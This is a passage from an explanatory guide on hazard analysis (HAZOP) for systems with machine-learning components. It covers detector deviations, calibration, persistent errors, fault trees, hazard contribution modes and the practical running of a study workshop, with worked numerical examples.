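| NO | Returns no class | Misses a pedestrian | Returns no distance |
| AS WELL AS | Returns two classes that exclude each other | Reports a phantom pedestrian, or draws two boxes around a real one | Returns two distances for one car |
| OTHER THAN | Classifies a red light as green | Finds a cyclist but calls her a pedestrian | Gives the distance to a different car |
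| MORE | – | Draws the box too large | Gives too long a distance |
| LESS | – | Draws the box too small | Gives too short a distance |
| REVERSE | – | – | Reports an approaching car as moving away |
| LATE | Returns the verdict after the mail service has delivered the message | First detects a pedestrian well after she comes into view | Gives a distance that was right half a second ago |

OTHER THAN usually needs more than one row. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* gives the example of traffic lights, where classifying a red light as green is a safety problem but classifying a green light as red only affects performance. A detector with six classes, like the underwater vehicle's, can confuse them in 6 × 5 = 30 ways, but the team needs a separate row only where the consequence differs.

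A LESS deviation in one component can cause a MORE deviation in the next, and vice versa. Suppose a car estimates a pedestrian's distance in metres by dividing 1,700 by the height of the bounding box in pixels. A pedestrian 34 metres away should have a box 50 pixels high. If the detector draws it 40 pixels high (LESS HEIGHT), the car calculates a distance of 42.5 metres (MORE DISTANCE) and plans its braking as if it had 8.5 metres more than it does.

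The usual measure of box errors, *intersection over union* (IoU), does not show whether a predicted box is too small or too large. IoU is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. If the true box covers 100 square pixels, a predicted box of 80 square pixels inside it has an IoU of 80/100 = 0.8. A predicted box of 125 square pixels that encloses the true box has an IoU of 100/125, also 0.8. A team that cares about distance should record the two errors separately.

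LATE needs a starting point, because a pedestrian on the horizon covers too few pixels for anyone to expect a detection. One solution is to allow the detector a set number of frames from the object's "birth", when it first covers a set number of pixels. A car travelling at 50 km/h with a camera that takes ten frames a second moves about four metres in three frames.

### Adelard's templates

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the British safety consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for arguing that an autonomous system with learned components is safe. Each template breaks a broad claim, such as "the system is acceptably safe", into smaller claims that a developer can support with evidence. The template for hazard analysis lists guideword walkthroughs and HAZOP as possible methods, but it does not supply guidewords for learned components.

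The templates help more with turning a deviation into a testable claim. Bloomfield and colleagues note that it may be impossible to show that a learned component always meets its requirements, so they recommend stating a threshold of acceptability. They give three example claims that developers of such sensors could plausibly have made at the time. The guidewords here are added for illustration.

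| Claim | Guidewords it covers |
|---|---|
| The system correctly identifies 95% of traffic lights in Vitoria, with 60% confidence | NO, OTHER THAN |
| The system identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least one second | NO, LATE |
| Adding a GPS guard reduces false detections of traffic lights by 80% | AS WELL AS |

Reading the claims this way exposes gaps. The pedestrian claim does not cover a child who runs out from behind a van and is visible for only half a second. The traffic-light claim does not distinguish classifying a red light as green from less dangerous mistakes, although Bloomfield and colleagues say elsewhere that perhaps only certain misclassifications lead to a hazard.

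A *guard* is a separate component that checks the sensor's output. A GPS guard might reject any traffic light that is not on a map of the area. It would also reject a real temporary light at roadworks, so a guard against AS WELL AS would have caused a case of NO. Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers to review every control for new failures of this kind.

The "60% confidence" in the first claim is how sure the developers are that the 95% figure is true. A model's confidence in a single output is a separate quantity that can deviate in its own ways.

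### Confidence as a parameter

An object detector usually gives each box a confidence, and the system discards boxes below some threshold. Raising the threshold removes phantoms, but it also removes real pedestrians whom the model detected with low confidence. Because the number decides which detections survive, it deserves its own rows in the worksheet:

- **NO CONFIDENCE:** the value is missing, and the next program fills the gap with 1.
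- **MORE CONFIDENCE:** the model is right less often than it claims.
- **LESS CONFIDENCE:** the model is right more often than it claims.
- **OTHER THAN CONFIDENCE:** the number expresses how likely it is that *something* is there, but the planner treats it as the probability that the something is a pedestrian.

The team needs many outputs to identify MORE or LESS. A model that gives a single wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 may be working correctly, because one in ten such answers should be wrong. The team has to compare the stated confidence with the share of outputs that were correct. If the two match at every level of confidence, the model has good *calibration*.

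The most common summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The analyst sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, and N is the total number of outputs. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs at two levels of confidence.

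| Confidence | Outputs | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.15 | MORE CONFIDENCE than warranted |
| 0.6 | 800 | 560 | 0.70 | 0.10 | LESS CONFIDENCE than warranted |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.11.

This total does not show that the two bins are wrong in opposite directions. Comparing overall averages would be even more misleading, because the model's average confidence is 0.66 and its overall accuracy is 0.71, which makes it look slightly too cautious. But if a car acts without further checks on any output with confidence above 0.8, it will act on 50 wrong outputs when the stated confidence implied only 20.

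Another model could have the same ECE and be much safer for this car. Suppose it gets 180 of the 200 outputs right at 0.9 confidence and 590 of the 800 at 0.6. The gaps are 0 and 0.1375, and the ECE is again 0.11. All the error is now LESS CONFIDENCE, which may make the car hesitate unnecessarily but does not lead it to trust outputs it should have checked. A worksheet should therefore set a limit on the gap in each direction for every bin that matters, as well as a limit on the ECE.

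A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. If a model is right 71% of the time and attaches 0.71 to every output, its ECE is zero, but the car cannot use that number to decide which outputs to check.

Developers can often improve calibration after training by adjusting the model's confidence scores, for example by replacing 0.9 with 0.75 and 0.6 with 0.70. Distribution shift can undo this correction. If the developers made it using pictures taken in clear weather, the car's confidence scores may still be too high in fog.

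### Errors that persist or flicker

Calibration and accuracy both treat outputs as separate events, but a car sees the same pedestrian in many frames. Suppose a detector misses her in 5% of frames. If each miss were independent of the last, the probability of missing her in three given frames in a row would be

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

In practice, whatever caused the first miss, such as a dark coat or a lamp post in front of her, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If each miss makes a miss in the next frame 80% likely, the probability becomes

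0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032, or about one in 31.

That is 256 times as high, although both detectors miss 5% of frames and would get the same score on an ordinary test. The ratio grows with the number of consecutive frames missed. The probability of missing her for ten frames in a row, or one second, is about one in 150 for the second detector and practically zero for the first.

Other errors can also persist. A phantom that appears in one frame may have no effect, while one that lasts for a second could make the car brake hard in front of a lorry. SHARD's analysts distinguish a message that goes missing once from one that stops altogether, and a team can make the same distinction here by adding error duration as a parameter.

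*Flicker* is the opposite problem, in which the detector finds the pedestrian, loses her and finds her again. If the car needs three detections in a row before it reacts, a detector that misses every third frame will never trigger the brakes, even though it is right two-thirds of the time. Flicker can also disrupt the tracking software, which links detections from successive frames to work out where someone is going. If the tracker treats each reappearance as a new person, it never gathers enough frames to estimate her speed.

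These patterns need different safeguards. Keeping a pedestrian in the car's map for a few frames after the detector loses her reduces flicker, but it doesn't help with someone the detector has never found, and it makes phantoms last longer. Requiring several detections in a row removes brief phantoms but makes every real detection LATE. At ten frames a second, a car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres between the first detection and the third. For persistent misses, the best protection is probably a second type of sensor, such as radar, as with the underwater vehicle's acoustic guidance.

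### From a deviation to a target

A worksheet can record that a misclassification might lead to a collision, but it doesn't tell the developers how many misclassifications are acceptable. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* proposes a way to find out by feeding the results of a HAZOP into a *fault tree*, a diagram that shows which combinations of failures produce an accident. The procedure works as follows:

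1. The analysts list the safety properties that the system must keep. For the underwater vehicle, one is a safe distance from the structures it inspects.
2. They run a HAZOP on deviations from those properties. If a safeguard introduces a new property, they add it to the list and repeat the study.
3. They turn the worksheet into chains of events. A HAZOP row may contain several causes and several consequences, so the analysts have to specify which cause leads to which consequence, and by what route.
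4. They combine the chains into fault trees. Causes become *basic events* at the bottom, consequences become *top events*, and logic gates join the events in between. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen.
5. They decide how often each top event may occur.
6. They work back down the tree to find probabilities for the basic events that would meet this target, trying several combinations to see which is the most practical.
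7. They estimate the learned component's actual reliability. If it falls short, the developers retrain the model or improve another component, and the analysts recalculate.

Some invented numbers show how steps 5 and 6 work. Suppose the vehicle may come too close to a structure at most once in 10,000 approaches. Mechanical failures alone cause this once in 20,000 approaches. The only other route is an AND gate: the vehicle misclassifies the structure in all three frames on which it bases its decision, and its acoustic guidance fails to correct the mistake. If the acoustic guidance fails 1% of the time, the highest acceptable probability p for the misclassification is given by

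0.00005 + 0.01 × p = 0.0001, so p = 0.005.

(Adding the probabilities at an OR gate is accurate enough when they are this small.)

Suppose the classifier is wrong in 5% of frames. If its errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.000125, and the classifier easily meets the target. If the errors persist as the missed pedestrian did, the probability is 0.032, more than six times the limit. The analysts could not tell from the error rate per frame which case applies.

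The AND gate depends on a similar assumption. Multiplying by 0.01 is valid only if the acoustic guidance fails independently of the camera. Assuming independence is reasonable for murky water, which affects the camera much more than sonar, but not for a fault in a power supply that both share.

### The figures in the underwater study

The researchers drew only part of the vehicle's fault tree. They explain how to pass probabilities up and down it but don't work through a calculation, because step 5 is still unresolved. They consider the average performance of human divers and remote operators a promising benchmark, but note that a lack of historical data could make it hard to use. This also explains the "X" in the worksheets of Qi and colleagues.

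For step 7, the researchers estimate the *probability of misclassification per random input*. They divide all possible inputs into small regions, estimate the error rate in each, and weight each rate by how often the system will receive inputs from that region. For example, if 90% of pictures show clear water with a 1% error rate and 10% show murky water with a 20% error rate, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.9%. If half of the pictures show murky water, the same model has an error rate of 10.5%. A reliability figure therefore can't be interpreted without a description of where the system will operate.

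To find the error rate in a region, the researchers feed the model many slightly altered versions of an input. They assume that all inputs in the same region have the same right answer. They take that answer from a labelled example if the region contains one, and otherwise from a vote among the model's predictions. The vote is a serious weakness, because if the model gives the same wrong answer throughout a region, that answer wins and the measured error rate is zero. The researchers acknowledge that the vote relies on a strong assumption if the model performs very badly in some regions.

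This can make the method's results look optimistic. In a demonstration with artificial data, the researchers divided a square into 62,500 regions. The model got 1.8% of ordinary test examples wrong, but the estimated probability of misclassification was 0.489%, with an upper bound of 0.490%. The upper bound is also doubtful, because it fits the researchers' formula only if the figure they report as a variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the upper bound should be about 0.88%.

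A picture from the vehicle contains 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers, so there are far too many regions to test. The researchers compressed each picture to eight numbers with a second learned model, used those numbers to estimate how common different kinds of picture are, and tested a random sample of regions. The table below separates what they measured from what they chose or assumed.

| Item | Value | Status |
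|---|---|---|
| Average precision over six objects | 0.917 | Measured on simulated pictures |
| Average precision for the docking cage | 0.911 | Measured on simulated pictures |
| Average precision for the oil barrel, the lowest of the six | 0.843 | Measured on simulated pictures |
| Size of each region | 0.06 | Chosen from the estimated distance between pictures of different objects |
| Match between the collected pictures and those the vehicle will meet | Representative | Assumed |
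| Distribution of inputs within a region | Uniform | Assumed |
| Main source of uncertainty | Testing only a sample of regions | Assumed |
| Acceptable rate of losing the safe distance | None | Not set |

*Average precision* summarises how well a detector finds objects of one class while avoiding false detections, across a range of confidence thresholds. A score of 0.911 for the docking cage doesn't mean that the vehicle misses it 8.9% of the time, so analysts can't enter the score directly into a fault tree. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the same difficulty in relating benchmark scores to operational failures.

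The choice of measure can reverse a decision. The researchers compared ordinary models with models given *adversarial training*, which uses pictures altered to fool the model. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, adversarial training raised the error rate on ordinary test pictures from 8.5% to 16.3%. But it cut the estimated probability of misclassification from 31.5% to 9.7%, because the adversarially trained model handled small disturbances better. Which model is safer depends on whether such disturbances occur in use as often as the method assumes.

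The same trade-off appeared in the underwater vehicle. Adversarial training improved its estimated reliability, but average precision for the docking cage fell from 0.911 to 0.715. The overall probability of misclassification could therefore fall while the vehicle gets worse at recognising the object it has to dock with, so a fault tree should have a separate basic event for each mistake that matters.

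The study also leaves persistent errors unresolved. The researchers count only the frame in which an object first appears so that they can treat inputs as independent. This simplifies the statistics, but losing the object in later frames then becomes a tracking error. They have not yet developed measures for tracking, box position or timing, so the method so far quantifies mainly OTHER THAN among the output guidewords.

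### Allowing for uncertainty

A best estimate is just as likely to be too low as too high, so a fault tree built on one may understate the risk. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using a *generalisation error bound* instead. This upper limit adds a margin to the error measured on the training data, so that the true error is very likely to be lower than the total. Analysts would use the limit to calculate the probability of the hazard, then compare the result with the highest rate they can tolerate. If the result is too high, the developers add training data and try again.

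The proposal has no worked example, and the bounds available for large neural networks in 2020 could exceed the measured error by orders of magnitude. Kaindl and Kramer also recognise that developers adding training data would mostly choose difficult and unusual cases, which would violate the mathematical assumption that the training data has the same mix as the data in use. They suggest that a model should give no answer when an input is outside the range it was trained for, which would turn some cases of OTHER THAN into NO. This helps only if the rest of the system can work without an answer.

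Testing on new data gives a simpler limit. If a classifier makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the analysts can be 95% confident that its error rate is below p once (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05. For the invented target of 0.005, this takes 598 approaches without a mistake. If the acoustic guidance failed 10% of the time instead of 1%, the target would tighten to 0.0005, and the number of approaches would rise to 5,990. Each trial has to be a separate approach, because the classifier may make the same mistake on a thousand frames from the same approach.

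## Hazards from accurate and inaccurate outputs

Counting a model's mistakes does not reveal correct outputs that are dangerous. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on the study of past disasters, points out that many accidents happen even when everything in a system works as intended. A benchmark score does not measure hazards, which are states of the whole system, because it describes only the model.

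In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) sort hazardous outputs by whether the output was accurate and whether the developers expected the model to perform that way. This gives four *hazard contribution modes*, shown here with the paper's examples.

| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A car correctly measures its distance from a lane marking that roadworkers have removed | A car estimates that the lane markings are farther away than they are |
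| **Unexpected** | An aircraft banks left to avoid a collision where the rules of the air require it to bank right | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

Performance is *expected* if the model does at least as well in use as in validation, on inputs that the system's requirements cover. It is *unexpected* if the developers neither anticipated the behaviour nor saw it during validation.

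Here, a classifier is accurate if it picks the right class, and a numerical predictor is accurate if its output is very close to the exact value. A reinforcement-learning model is accurate if it chooses the action that earns the most reward. *Error* is the gap between the output and the reference, which is the right class, the exact value or the highest-reward action. The reference need not come from the system's requirements, so a model can match it perfectly and still do something dangerous.

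### Three limits and five errors

Smith and colleagues compare each output with three limits:

- The **bounds on accuracy** determine how close to the reference an output must be to count as accurate.
- The **requirement** sets the largest acceptable error. An output outside the bounds on accuracy may still meet the requirement, but one that breaks the requirement has failed.
- The **safety threshold** marks the point at which an output can put the system in a hazardous state.

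Their diagram shows five errors, labelled ε1 to ε5. To illustrate them with invented numbers, suppose a model estimates the distance to a car 20 metres ahead. An estimate within 0.5 metres of the true distance counts as accurate, and the requirement allows an error of up to 2 metres. The road is wet and there is little room to spare, so overestimating the distance by more than 0.3 metres is unsafe.

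| Error | Estimate | Accurate? | Meets the requirement? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε1 | 19.0 m | No | Yes | Yes |
| ε2 | 20.1 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ε3 | 20.4 m | Yes | Yes | No |
| ε4 | 21.0 m | No | Yes | No |
| ε5 | 23.0 m | No | No | No |

Only the last three contribute to a hazard. ε3 belongs to the accurate mode, while ε4 and ε5 belong to the mode with error.

ε1 is larger than ε3 but safer, because it makes the car keep a longer gap. Smith and colleagues describe the five errors as magnitudes, but with a fixed threshold on magnitude alone, a larger error could never be safe while a smaller one was unsafe. The team therefore has to record the direction of the error here too, as it does for bounding boxes.

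ε4 shows that the requirement itself can be at fault. The developers could prove that every estimate is within 2 metres of the truth, and the car would still be unsafe. Smith and colleagues group ε4 with ε5 because both are hazardous, but a worksheet should separate them. The team can deal with ε4 by tightening the requirement, whereas ε5 calls for a better model or another safeguard.

An output can also fail without causing a hazard. An estimate of 17 metres would break the requirement but only make the car stay further back. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that mistakes an animal crossing the road for a pedestrian and stops.

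### How the four modes arise

In the first lane example, roadworkers have removed a marking, but the model still detects it. It accurately locates the old line and measures the distance to it, so the car may drift into the next lane. Smith and colleagues attribute the hazard to training data that omitted removed and temporary markings. They classify this as expected performance because the safety analysis had identified the condition, or could have, and the developers did not allow for it.

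Tighter accuracy bounds would fix ε3 but would not help here, because the model is measuring from the wrong line. Whether the output counts as accurate depends on the wording of the design intent. The output is right if the intent is "distance to the lane marking" but wrong if it is "distance to the edge of the lane now in use", in which case analysts could have found the error with the guideword OTHER THAN. An accurate but hazardous output is often a sign that the team chose the wrong intent. Analysts using SHARD can notice this when they ask whether a flow would be safe if it behaved exactly as intended.

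The second lane example involves ordinary markings. Errors can come from the sensor, its position on the car, image preparation and the merging of data from several sensors. If the developers ignore how these errors affect the safety threshold, the model may place the lane boundary too far away, and a correction meant to keep the car in its lane can steer it out of the lane. An attacker who alters the input can also push a safe output over the threshold.

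A drone learns to avoid collisions by trial and error, and earns rewards for banking left because that is a good move in some situations. It then meets another aircraft head-on at short range, where the rules require both to bank right. If the other pilot banks right but the drone banks left, they turn towards the same side, because they are facing each other, and may collide. The drone's choice was accurate only according to its reward, which didn't include the rule.

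The model missed a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background in poor visibility. The validation set did not adequately cover this rare combination, so the model's good average performance on that set did not reveal the problem.

Expected and unexpected cases are not clearly distinct. The rules of the air are published, so a pilot on the team could have foreseen the head-on encounter, and the removed markings were missing from the training data, just as unusual encounters might be. Whether a case is unexpected depends on what the developers knew, so it stops being unexpected once a HAZOP team writes it on its worksheet.

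### Prevention and detection

Smith and colleagues think developers can manage the expected modes largely by prevention, because developers know which conditions to prepare for. They can add those conditions to the training and test data. They can also change the *objective function*, the formula that training optimises, to penalise outputs associated with a hazard, and they can test the model against the safety threshold as well as for average accuracy.

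Because developers cannot collect images of situations they have not anticipated, Smith and colleagues rely more on runtime detection and recovery for the unexpected modes. A monitor can block outputs that cross a safety limit, or a mechanism can disconnect the model. The system can also include a second, differently built version of the same function and treat disagreement between the two as a warning. A fuller description of the operating environment and better validation should also reduce the number of unexpected modes.

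This is a sensible division of effort, but detection is hardest in the cases that most need it. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn and colleagues (2023) observe that monitors for surprising inputs are difficult to specify because the surprises are not known in advance. Many of the monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned models. A monitor can check the outputs instead, but then someone has to define which outputs are safe. For the most critical aircraft functions, the monitor would have to detect every failure condition of the model under all operating conditions, and Fenn and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is feasible.

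Hazards from accurate outputs can be difficult to detect. A second camera would probably detect the same old lane marking, and the model's high confidence in its measurement would be justified, so comparing cameras or checking confidence would probably not reveal the hazard. A monitor for the whole system is more likely to detect it. For example, it could respond to the shrinking distance between two aircraft without identifying why the drone banked left. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines safety at this level, as keeping the whole system out of a set of unsafe states, and studies how to correct a perception model's output at run time to achieve that.

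### A second pass over each output

Smith and colleagues envisage using the modes alongside FMEA, and a HAZOP team can use them in a similar way. After applying the guidewords to an output node, the team goes back to the node with four questions:

- **Expected and accurate:** In conditions we know about, could a correct output be dangerous?
- **Expected with error:** Which errors would be dangerous, including any that the requirement allows?
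- **Unexpected and accurate:** If the model did exactly what we trained it to do in a situation we had not considered, what would keep the system safe?
- **Unexpected with error:** If the model were wrong in such a situation, what would detect the problem, and what would take over?

The team will already have found most of the answers to the question about expected errors by applying the guidewords, so it mainly needs to add the safety threshold to those rows. For the two questions about unexpected performance, the team starts from the safeguards, because it cannot list causes it has not imagined.

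The row below applies the first question to the lane-keeping car. The output, the cause, and the danger of leaving the lane come from the paper, and the rest is illustrative.

| Mode | Output | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | Correct distance to a marking that roadworkers have removed | Training data contains no removed or temporary markings | Car enters the next lane and may hit another vehicle | None, because the distance is plausible and the model is confident | Redefine the output as the distance to the edge of the lane now in use; add roadworks pictures labelled to match; return control to the driver where markings conflict |

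The developers should redefine the output before adding roadworks pictures. Otherwise, annotators may label the old lines as valid markings, and the model will get better at following them. Returning control to the driver also requires a component that can detect conflicting markings, which the team should study as a new node.

The team can draw on the safety argument that Smith and colleagues outline for this mode to decide whether the safeguards are enough. For each output, the developers must show either that it is harmless when accurate or that the system blocks it when it crosses the safety threshold. The second option depends on the system being able to detect the crossing. In the example, neither condition is met until the developers have carried out at least some of the actions.

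### Passing the safety threshold down to the model

The safety threshold is the weakest part of the scheme. Smith and colleagues chose the threshold in their diagram arbitrarily, and for simplicity they treat the whole system's threshold and the model's as equivalent. They say that in practice developers should derive the model's threshold from the system's, but the paper doesn't cover how to do this.

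Suppose a car's wheels are 40 cm from the edge of its lane. Imperfect steering can use up 15 cm of that margin and a slow reaction another 10 cm, which leaves 15 cm for errors in the model's distance estimate. In a narrow lane at roadworks, the wheels may be only 25 cm from the edge, which leaves no room for error in the estimate. A single error threshold for the model would be too strict on the open road or too loose at the roadworks.

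*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) starts with safety requirements expressed in words. Developers identify how the model could contribute to the system's hazards, then write requirements to control those contributions, taking account of the system's design and operating environment. These requirements do not yet specify a measure of model performance. This is a good starting point, but someone still has to translate the requirements into numerical targets that developers can test.

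*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) attempts that step for an emergency braking system that uses a camera to detect one kind of sign. Like the underwater study, it uses a fault tree to derive performance requirements for the learned component from the system's safety targets. For simplicity, it assumes that the camera works normally, that preparing the images adds nothing unwanted, and that nothing else in the scene could be mistaken for the sign. In lane keeping, the same assumptions would exclude the removed marking and several of the errors that make a lane seem too far away.

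Pai also co-wrote the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024). The report states that measures of model performance "do not readily relate to safety objectives". It adds that for functions such as perception, developers cannot easily trace a general requirement to the data meant to teach the model the required behaviour.

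Sharifi and colleagues go further and question whether a fixed threshold exists. They pair a driving scenario with a sequence of model outputs, run the pair in a simulator and check whether the car breaks a safety rule, such as staying at least 1.5 metres from any vehicle in front. Some features of the simulation, including pedestrian movement, are random, and small changes in the input can produce very different behaviour, so the researchers define an unsafe region by probability. In a "5%-unsafe" region, more than 5% of the pairs break the rule.

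Finding the edge of such a region takes many simulations. If 2 out of 40 nearby combinations are unsafe, the estimated unsafe share is 5%, but the formula that Sharifi and colleagues use gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 17%. They designed a search that evolves scenarios and outputs together. It found more distinct parts of the boundary than random search or a standard genetic algorithm. Because the search varies the outputs directly instead of testing one trained model, its results can remain useful after retraining.

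A HAZOP team could use such a search to replace a guessed threshold with a measured one. Sharifi and colleagues argue that expert methods such as HAZOP are not enough on their own, because the components interact in complex ways and learned models are opaque. However, their search covers only the conditions included in its scenarios. The scenarios varied the weather, the map, the traffic and the number of pedestrians, but not the state of the lane markings, so the search would not have found the hazard at the roadworks, though an expert who had driven through roadworks might have.

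### Later use

Smith and colleagues support the four modes only with examples and did not try them on a working system. They say that their lists of modes, causes and safeguards are not meant to be complete. They also exclude interactions between components, although they recognise that a component's contribution to a hazard often depends on those interactions.

No trial appears to have been published since then. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where Smith worked, records only two citations of *Hazard contribution modes of machine learning components* in Scopus, a database of academic papers. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) cites the paper, but it is a survey of publications about safety arguments. In discussing how to identify failures of aircraft software, Fenn and colleagues present SHARD's five guidewords and recommend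 further work on whether AI needs additional ones.

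## Running the workshop

The fictional hospital's early-warning model has twelve nodes for a team to study: the six data steps, from collection to delivery, plus labelling, training, testing, deployment, the model's risk score and the nurse's response.

### Before the team meets

The hospital first has to settle the scope. *Automation for HAZOP study* (Elhosary and Moselhi, 2024) lists a poorly defined scope among the method's known weaknesses. The study should include the nurse's response, because the team can't judge consequences without it. The leader also has to record which versions of the model, training data and labelling rules the team is studying.

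The timing of the study is a compromise. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, prefer to hold it as early in the design phase as possible, while it can still influence the design. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, warns from experience that a team that meets too early will spend its sessions finishing the design. He wants a separate design review first, because he doubts that people can check that a design will work and look for ways to break it in the same meeting.

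A learned model probably needs more than one study date. The team should study the labelling rules before anyone labels the data, but it can't properly study the nurse's response until somebody has chosen an alert threshold and designed the screen. The hospital could hold the study in two parts.

Training a model is more like a batch process, which makes one load at a time, than a continuous flow. The drawing should therefore include what ASEMS Online calls for in batch processes: every step, the condition for moving to the next one, and any "watchdog" that raises an alarm or stops the process when a step takes too long. In the hospital, training might start only after the labels pass a check, and a watchdog might stop the nightly import if it has not finished by 4 a.m. The data engineer should compare the drawing with the programs that actually run.

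Whoever runs a node then writes its intent in a sentence or two, including limits. For labelling, the intent might be, "Mark a past reading as 'got worse' if the patient died or needed unplanned intensive care within 24 hours." Finally, the leader chooses the guidewords. Suppose the hospital uses NO, MORE, LESS, AS WELL AS, PART OF, OTHER THAN, EARLY and LATE, and applies them to four parameters at each node. For most data steps, these are amount, content, timing and the patient's identity. The risk score would need confidence as one of its four parameters.

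### Who needs to be in the room

Qi and colleagues ask for specialists who know a system's operation, maintenance and engineering design. A workshop on a learning system also needs people who know how the data was produced, because this is often undocumented.

| Role | What this person knows that the others do not | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | How to run a HAZOP, and which questions the team has skipped | Notices that every answer so far has assumed a day shift |
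| Recorder | What the team has agreed, as opposed to discussed | Points out that two people mean different things by "missing" |
| Data engineer | How the programs treat gaps, delays and duplicates | The server repeats the last pulse reading for up to six hours |
| Labeller | How people applied the rules to awkward cases | Labellers counted every move to intensive care, including planned ones after surgery |
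| Model developer | What went into training and what the tests left out | The test data contains no stays shorter than a day |
| Operator, here a nurse | What people do with the output on a busy shift | Night staff silence repeated alerts |
| Domain expert, here an intensive care doctor | What a reading means for the patient | Some heart drugs hold the pulse down, so a normal pulse can hide a problem |

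Feltoe wants a leader who is independent of the project, which rules out a designer who would defend the design or a project manager who would defend the budget. The leader should be an expert in HAZOP, while the team provides expertise in the design. According to ASEMS Online, however, it is vital, at least for batch processes, that the leader understands the process in some detail beforehand. Someone who has worked on a different hospital's model might have both the independence and the understanding.

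The recorder has to understand the discussion too, so Feltoe advises against using an administrator. He suggests a young engineer who types reasonably fast and is willing to slow the meeting down. Everyone should be able to see the worksheet on a screen as the recorder fills it in, because each member is responsible for checking it.

The labeller is the easiest person to leave out, especially if an outside company did the labelling. The hospital might offer to phone the company if a question comes up, but Feltoe points out that someone available only on request can answer only the questions others raise. Nobody would phone the labeller to ask about planned moves to intensive care unless they already suspected a problem.

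### How long it takes

Twelve nodes, four parameters and eight guidewords give 12 × 4 × 8 = 384 cells. At five minutes each, the team needs 32 hours. Feltoe recommends starting at 8 a.m. and finishing at 3 p.m., with a first session of an hour and a half and a break every hour after that. This leaves perhaps five and a half hours of discussion a day, so the study would take seven people about six days.

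If the leader strikes out 60% of the cells beforehand, 154 remain. They take about 13 hours, or two and a half days.

That share is a reasonable guess, because the analysts in Guiochet's three robot studies dropped 55%, 70% and 94% of the deviations from their use cases and sequence diagrams. However, those analysts considered each deviation before dropping it, and a leader who spends half a minute on each of the hospital's 384 cells will need more than three hours to prepare. The data engineer and the model developer should help, and the whole team should see the list of struck-out cells so that anyone can restore one.

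Five minutes per cell may be the more doubtful assumption. Pumfrey's braking study averaged roughly four hours per deviation, although that included repeated work. At ten minutes per cell, the hospital's total would rise from 13 hours to almost 26.

Feltoe says the two most common problems are too little time and a poor or missing design review. Managers often tell the leader how many days are available before anyone has counted the nodes. He advises leaders to study the most important nodes properly, list the others as not done and ask for another date. He rejects quick "mini" studies, but lets teams skip nodes that are exact duplicates. For example, two wards with the same monitors could share a collection node, but not the node for the nurse's response if one ward has twice as many patients per nurse.

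### In the session

Filling in a single row can take knowledge that no one person in the team has. Suppose the leader applies OTHER THAN to the content of the labels. The labeller mentions the planned moves to intensive care, and the model developer realises that the model may have learned to treat ordinary preparation for surgery as a warning sign. The nurse says that the surgical ward gets so many false alerts that staff have begun to ignore them. The doctor explains how quickly a patient with internal bleeding could die if staff ignored a real alert. The data engineer adds that the operating schedule records which moves were planned.

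At this point the team will want to design the new labelling process. Feltoe tells leaders to stop such discussions unless the solution is obvious and everyone agrees.

Designers can also become defensive and explain why each deviation "can't happen". Feltoe opens his studies by assuming that the design works perfectly, then asks the designers to help break it. A model developer may answer every question with the model's test score. The leader can reply that the team is assuming the model is wrong in this case and wants to know what happens next.

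If one person dominates, Feltoe suggests putting questions to other people by name, or making the dominant person the recorder. Making them the recorder seems risky, since the recorder chooses the words of every row. Feltoe considers silence the first sign of a tired team, and he would put a weekend in the middle of a five-day study. A team that works through the pipeline from start to finish will be most tired when it reaches the risk score and the nurse's response, where mistakes can hurt someone. The leader might schedule those nodes for a morning.

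### Closing the actions

Each action needs a single owner, a date and a test of whether it is finished. Nobody can tell when "improve the labels" is complete. A better action is for the data engineer to mark all planned moves by 14 March, and for the model developer then to report how many false alerts occur on the surgical ward with the old labels and with the new ones.

ASEMS Online lists following through on actions as one of the four aims of any HAZOP. Feltoe suggests that a senior manager sign off the report before the plant starts up, after confirming that the owners have finished every action or the company has formally accepted any exceptions. For hazards that need no action, he wants the report to state that existing controls are enough.

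Guiochet's analysts also kept a list of the assumptions behind their work for domain experts to confirm. The hospital's list might include "all wards use the same type of monitor". The team shouldn't count this assumption as a safeguard until someone has checked it.

### When to reopen a study

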